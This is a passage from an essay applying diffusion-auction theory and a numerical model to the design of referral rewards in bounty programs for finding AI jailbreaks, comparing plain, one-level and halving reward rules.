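- Voluntary participation: nobody who acts honestly ends up worse off than by staying away.
- Truthfulness: people do best by stating what the item is worth to them and inviting everyone they know, whatever the others do.
- No loss: the seller never pays out more than it takes in.

Li, Hao and Zhao (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Diffusion Auctions*, proved that no rule can guarantee all four.

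### A small sale that loses $6,000

An invented example with two buyers, Mia and Noah, shows why. The seller knows Mia, and only Mia knows Noah. The item is worth $4,000 to Mia, $10,000 to Noah and nothing to the seller.

1. If Mia tells nobody, she is the only buyer. An efficient rule must then sell to her however little she bids, so she can get the item for practically nothing.
2. If she invites Noah, he gets the item, so the seller must pay her at least what she has given up. The seller can't take her word for that amount, because she would exaggerate. She could value the item at anything up to $10,000 and still lose to Noah, so the rule has to pay her $10,000.
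3. Noah should win whenever the item is worth more to him than to Mia, so the seller can't charge him more than $4,000. If the price rose with his bid, he would bid less.
4. The seller takes in $4,000 and pays out $10,000.

Longer chains can make the loss much bigger. The standard efficient and truthful rule, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, pays people according to how much their presence adds for everyone else. *Mechanism Design in Social Networks* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2017) applies it to a line of buyers in which only the last one wants the item. If any of the others were missing, the sale would fail, so each of them receives the item's full value, while the winner pays nothing. In a line of 14 people, the length of the balloon hunt's longest chain, a seller with a $10,000 item would lose $130,000.

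The general proof shows that no other payments would leave the seller better off than these while keeping efficiency, truthfulness and voluntary participation. These payments sometimes produce a loss, so every rule with those three properties sometimes does too.

### What other rules give up

Several rules avoid the loss by relaxing one of the other aims. The table applies four rules to Mia and Noah.

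| Rule | Who gets the item | Noah pays | Mia receives | Seller keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Noah | $4,000 | $10,000 | −$6,000 | Avoiding a loss |
| Information diffusion | Mia, for free | $0 | $0 | $0 | Efficiency |
| Truthful referral | Noah | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 | Truthful bids |
| Lottery | Noah (60%) or Mia (40%) | $7,000 if he wins | $7,000 if he wins | $0 | Some efficiency |

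The information diffusion mechanism, from the 2017 paper, works like a series of resales. Mia keeps the item because she would be the highest bidder if she hadn't invited Noah. The truthful referral mechanism, from Zhang and Tang's *A Truthful Referral Auction Over Networks* (2023), gives people a reason to invite everyone they know, but Mia can raise her reward to almost $10,000 by pretending the item is worth almost that much to her.

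The most recent of these rules is the lottery in *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which sets each person's chance of winning according to how far their bid exceeds the earlier bids in the chain. The seller must know the highest value anyone could place on the item, here $10,000. The new owner values the item at $7,600 on average, compared with $4,000 under the information diffusion mechanism. The guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. If the buyer who values the item most values it at the known maximum, the lottery achieves at least half of the best possible value on average. If that buyer values it at a fifth of the maximum, the guarantee falls to a tenth.

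The three rules that avoid a loss all leave the seller with no money, because the seller can't reach anyone without Mia. More direct contacts would help. In *Approximate Revenue Maximization for Diffusion Auctions*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2025) add a minimum price to the information diffusion mechanism and prove that a seller with ρ direct contacts then earns at least 1 − 1/ρ of the highest revenue possible in any network of the same size. The minimum share is half with two contacts, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

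Huang and colleagues derive this for buyers whose values are spread evenly between zero and a known maximum. Under the same assumption, their formula for an ordinary auction shows that a seller with 100 contacts would earn about 98% of the maximum without any invitations, so referrals could add very little. Anthropic's 2025 contest showed that the ability to find jailbreaks is much less evenly spread, so reaching more people could matter a great deal even to an organiser with many seeds.

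The minimum price also must not depend on who invites whom. The most profitable price would depend on the shape of the network, and Huang and colleagues give an example in which a buyer lowers it by not inviting a friend. An organiser that cut its rewards as more people joined would give people a similar reason not to invite others.

### Paying people what they contribute

In *Fair Diffusion Auctions*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when the seller tries to reward everyone in proportion to their contribution. They measure each person's contribution with the Shapley value, a standard tool for dividing joint gains. It is the average of what that person adds on joining, taken over every possible order in which people could join. In the sale above, the seller's contribution is $4,000, Mia's is $4,000 and Noah's is $2,000, which add up to the $10,000 the item is worth to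 Noah.

If Mia and Noah get their full shares, the seller must cover any shortfall. The seller keeps $4,000 if Noah gets the item. If Mia gets it, the sale produces only $4,000 of value, but the two buyers are still due $6,000, so the seller loses $2,000.

Gu and colleagues' rule is truthful and guarantees each buyer of a single item at least half of their share on average. It takes people in random order and gives each person only one turn. The item goes unsold in four of the six possible orders of the seller, Mia and Noah, and the seller loses about $2,700 on average.

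Smaller shares leave more for the seller. If Mia and Noah got half of theirs, $3,000 in total, the seller would keep $7,000 from an efficient sale. Even if the rule sometimes chose the wrong buyer and produced only $9,000 of value on average, the seller would keep $6,000, more than from an efficient sale with full shares. This is the trade-off between revenue and efficiency: a seller can prefer a rule that wastes some value if it also pays less to other people. (The paper's text says that the upper limit on revenue rises with fairness, but its formula shows that it falls.)

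An organiser has a similar choice when it decides how much of a jailbreak's value to pay to finders and recruiters. Larger rewards can bring in more people and raise coverage, but beyond some point any further increase costs more than the extra findings are worth, and the organiser would earn more by leaving some flaws unfound.

### From selling an item to buying findings

An organiser is a buyer, so its position is the reverse of the seller's. *Combinatorial Procurement Auction in Social Networks* (Guo, Hao and Li, 2022) studies the buyer's case, in which suppliers invite other suppliers. Here "no loss" means the buyer never pays more than it would spend doing the work itself.

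The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule can make a developer pay more for a jailbreak than it would spend finding it itself. Suppose the developer could find a jailbreak for $50,000, Mia could find it for $30,000, and Noah, whom Mia referred, could find it for $10,000. The rule would pay Noah $30,000, the cost of the next-best supplier. It would pay Mia $40,000, the difference between the developer's cost and Noah's. The developer would pay $70,000 in total, $20,000 more than if it had done the work itself.

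Buying several findings at once makes it harder to keep people honest. *Selling Multiple Items via Social Networks* (2019) proposed a rule for selling several identical items, but Guo and colleagues report that people can gain by lying under it. In one of their examples for buyers of services, a supplier gets some of the work by inviting two others, whose arrival pushes out a rival.

Fake accounts add to the cost. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, Mia could place a fake account between herself and Noah and collect a second reward. *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) proves that any rule without a lottery that prevents both fake accounts and losses will, in some networks, achieve almost none of the possible value. In the paper's simulations of networks with 100 buyers, the average loss of value was small. But the simpler of its two rules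 pays introducers nothing unless the seller has outside evidence that some participants are real, which an organiser can get by checking identities.

The impossibility result doesn't apply directly to a bounty, because the organiser sets a price instead of collecting bids, and people decide whether to try. The halving rule never pays out more than the sum set aside, and nobody has to take part, but it doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome. If Noah needs $12,000 to make a search worthwhile, he won't search when the finder's reward is $10,000, even if the jailbreak is worth $50,000 to the developer.

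Auction theory also leaves out much of what an organiser needs to know. Buyers in an auction know what the item is worth to them, but red-teamers can't be sure of finding anything. *Selling Multiple Items via Social Networks* assumes that inviting people costs nothing, and the other models leave out the effort of persuading friends to join. The organiser's main unknowns are how many friends will join and how hard they will work for a smaller prize. A numerical model can show how much the results depend on each.

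### Three ways to divide $20,000

Suppose a developer sets aside $20,000 for each finding and reaches 100 seeds directly. It can choose among three rules:

- Rule A, a plain bounty, pays the finder the whole $20,000.
- Rule B, a one-level rule, pays the finder $18,000 and the finder's direct recruiter $2,000.
- Rule C, the halving rule, pays the finder $10,000, the recruiter $5,000, the next person $2,500 and so on.

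If there is no recruiter to pay, the developer keeps the money. The model makes three further assumptions.

The branching factor is 0 under the plain bounty, 0.3 under the one-level rule and 0.8 under the halving rule, which gives 100, 143 and 500 searchers respectively. The 0.8 comes from the balloon hunt, and the other two branching factors are guesses.

All searchers are equally good and respond to money in the same way. The number of findings is proportional to

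searchers × (finder's pay / $20,000)^e

where e is the reward elasticity. Google's 2024 reward increase supplies three possible values for it: 0.24 for bugs of high or critical severity, 1.34 for high-merit reports and 7.24 for the most sensitive products.

Finally, every finding is new. (A later step drops this assumption.)

The halving rule cuts the finder's pay in half. At the middle elasticity, 1.34, each searcher then produces 0.5^1.34, or about 40%, of what they would produce for the full prize. There are five times as many searchers, so total findings almost double. The table gives the results for all three elasticities, counting the plain bounty's findings as 100.

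| Elasticity | A: plain bounty | B: one-level | C: halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 100 | 139 | 423 |
| 1.34 | 100 | 124 | 198 |
| 7.24 | 100 | 67 | 3 |

The halving rule finds the most when e, which measures how strongly people respond to pay, is below about 2.1. The one-level rule finds the most when e is between 2.1 and 3.4, and the plain bounty does when e is higher still. The halving rule finds far more than the others if people barely respond to pay, but almost nothing if they respond as strongly as Google's hunters seemed to for the company's most sensitive products.

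Recruits may also be worse than the seeds. The halving rule then beats the plain bounty only if

growth in searchers × their relative quality > 2^e

With growth at 5 and searchers of equal quality, the two rules break even at an elasticity (e) of 2.32. If the average searcher under the halving rule is only half as good, they break even at 1.32. In that case, the two rules would produce almost the same number of findings at the middle elasticity of 1.34, 99 against 100.

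### What a finding costs

These comparisons make the halving rule look more expensive than it is, because short chains leave money unspent. A fifth of the 500 searchers are seeds. When a seed finds something, the developer pays $10,000 and keeps the rest. Another 16% of searchers are the seeds' direct recruits, whose findings cost $15,000 each, and the next 13% cost $17,500 each. Averaged over all levels, a finding costs

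$20,000 × (1 − 1/6) ≈ $16,700

The one-level rule costs $18,600 on average, since only 30% of its searchers have a recruiter.

The developer could make the two rules cost the same by offering a plain bounty of $16,700. Searchers under the halving rule would then find more as long as e stayed below about 3.15, or below about 1.8 if they were half as good as those under the plain bounty.

### Duplicates

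Coverage grows more slowly than the number of reports. Suppose the model has 100 flaws, each valid report is equally likely to concern any of them, and the plain bounty brings in 100 valid reports. The chance that N reports all miss a given flaw is 0.99^N, so expected coverage is 1 − 0.99^N.

With an elasticity of 1.34, coverage is about 63% under the plain bounty, 71% under the one-level rule and 86% under the halving rule. The halving rule brings in almost twice as many reports as the plain bounty but increases the number of flaws found by only 36%. Its coverage would be 99% at the lowest elasticity and 3% at the highest.

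Even these figures probably make the halving rule look better than it is. If the developer pays only for the first report of each flaw, 63% of valid reports earn money under the plain bounty but only 44% under the halving rule. Experienced hunters would expect some of their reports to go unpaid as duplicates. If they respond to this lower expected pay with the same elasticity of 1.34, coverage falls to 68% under the one-level rule and 78% under the halving rule.

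### Checking costs and rewards on top of the prize

Each additional searcher also submits some invalid reports. Suppose each distinct flaw is worth $50,000 to the developer, and each searcher's invalid reports cost $1,000 to check (ten reports at $100 each, for example). Checking invalid reports would then cost $500,000 for the 500 searchers under the halving rule, compared with $100,000 for the 100 under the plain bounty.

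The developer could also pay referral rewards on top of a full $20,000 prize, as Climate CoLab did. The finder's pay stays the same, so the elasticity no longer matters. If recruitment is as before, adding $2,000 for the direct recruiter would bring in 143 reports at an average cost of $20,600 per paid finding. Adding rewards along the whole chain, starting with $10,000 for the direct recruiter and halving at each step, would bring in 500 reports at an average of about $33,300 per paid finding.

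The next table compares all five schemes at an elasticity of 1.34, before any adjustment for how hunters respond to duplicates. Revenue is the value of the flaws found minus rewards and checking costs.

| Scheme | Coverage | Average reward cost per flaw | Revenue with checking at $1,000 per searcher | Revenue with checking at $2,000 per searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain bounty | 63% | $20,000 | $1.80 million | $1.70 million |
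| B: one-level | 71% | $18,600 | $2.09 million | $1.95 million |
| C: halving | 86% | $16,700 | $2.38 million | $1.88 million |
| One-level, on top of full prize | 76% | $20,600 | $2.10 million | $1.95 million |
| Halving, on top of full prize | 99% | $33,300 | $1.16 million | $0.66 million |

If the checking cost doubles, the one-level rule earns more than the halving rule. Among the three ways of dividing $20,000, the halving rule earns the most when checking costs less than about $1,800 per searcher. The one-level rule earns the most between about $1,800 and $7,800, and the plain bounty does above that. A developer that can filter out bad reports cheaply can therefore afford many more recruits.

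The two one-level schemes earn almost the same revenue. The version with the full prize covers five percentage points more, and the developer doesn't have to guess how finders would react to a pay cut.

Adding halving referral rewards to the full prize finds nearly every flaw but brings in the least revenue. It finds about 13 more flaws than dividing the $20,000 and costs about $1.9 million more in rewards. That is worthwhile only if each extra flaw is worth more than about $143,000 to the developer. A jailbreak that could help someone build a biological weapon might be worth that much.

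But the developer could spend the money on a larger plain prize instead. Raising the prize to $33,300 would bring in about 198 reports at an elasticity of 1.34, far fewer than the 500 from referral rewards. At an elasticity of 7.24, it would bring in about 4,000. The two approaches again bring in the same number of reports at an elasticity of about 3.15.

### Which assumptions decide the result

The elasticity matters most, and Google's data leave it very uncertain for the best findings. The halving rule beats the plain bounty when the elasticity is below 2.32. For severe bugs, the 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.58, far below that point. For high-merit reports, it is 0.36 to 5.39, so either rule could do better. For the most sensitive products, the interval starts at 2.20, just below the break-even point, and almost all of it favours the plain bounty.

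The elasticities also come from a case where Google raised its rewards, but the model uses them to predict the effect of a cut. Experts may leave for another company's higher bounty, while newcomers who joined because a friend asked may hardly notice the cut. The halving rule could then lose the experts, which would hurt most in a search for difficult jailbreaks.

The branching factors matter almost as much. With searchers of equal quality, the halving rule beats the plain bounty only if its factor is above 0.15 when e is 0.24, 0.61 when e is 1.34 and 0.99 when e is 7.24. Nobody has measured the factor for red-teamers, who probably have fewer suitable friends than balloon hunters did. If the halving rule's factor were 0.3, the same as the one-level rule's, it would produce 56 findings when e is 1.34, against the plain bounty's 100. Its advantage in the model therefore depends on the assumption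 that payments further up the chain raise the factor from 0.3 to 0.8, which no experiment has tested.

The zero for the plain bounty is also too low, because people sometimes tell their friends about an offer without being paid to. In the balloon hunt, MIT recruited only about three times as many people as Georgia Tech, which paid its helpers nothing. If the halving rule only tripled the number of searchers, it would break even with the plain bounty at an elasticity of about 1.6.

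Coverage depends on both how many recruits there are and what they know. The duplicate calculation assumes that any searcher could find any flaw. If the 500 people under the halving rule all used methods that could reveal only the same 70 flaws, coverage at the middle elasticity would be 66%, only slightly above the plain bounty's 63%. But recruits with unfamiliar methods could find flaws that the seeds would never have found, a benefit the model omits.

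The model also assumes that recruiters keep searching and that everyone is honest. If finders used fake accounts under the halving rule, they would regain most of their incentive to search, but so little would be left for real recruiters that the branching factor would probably fall.
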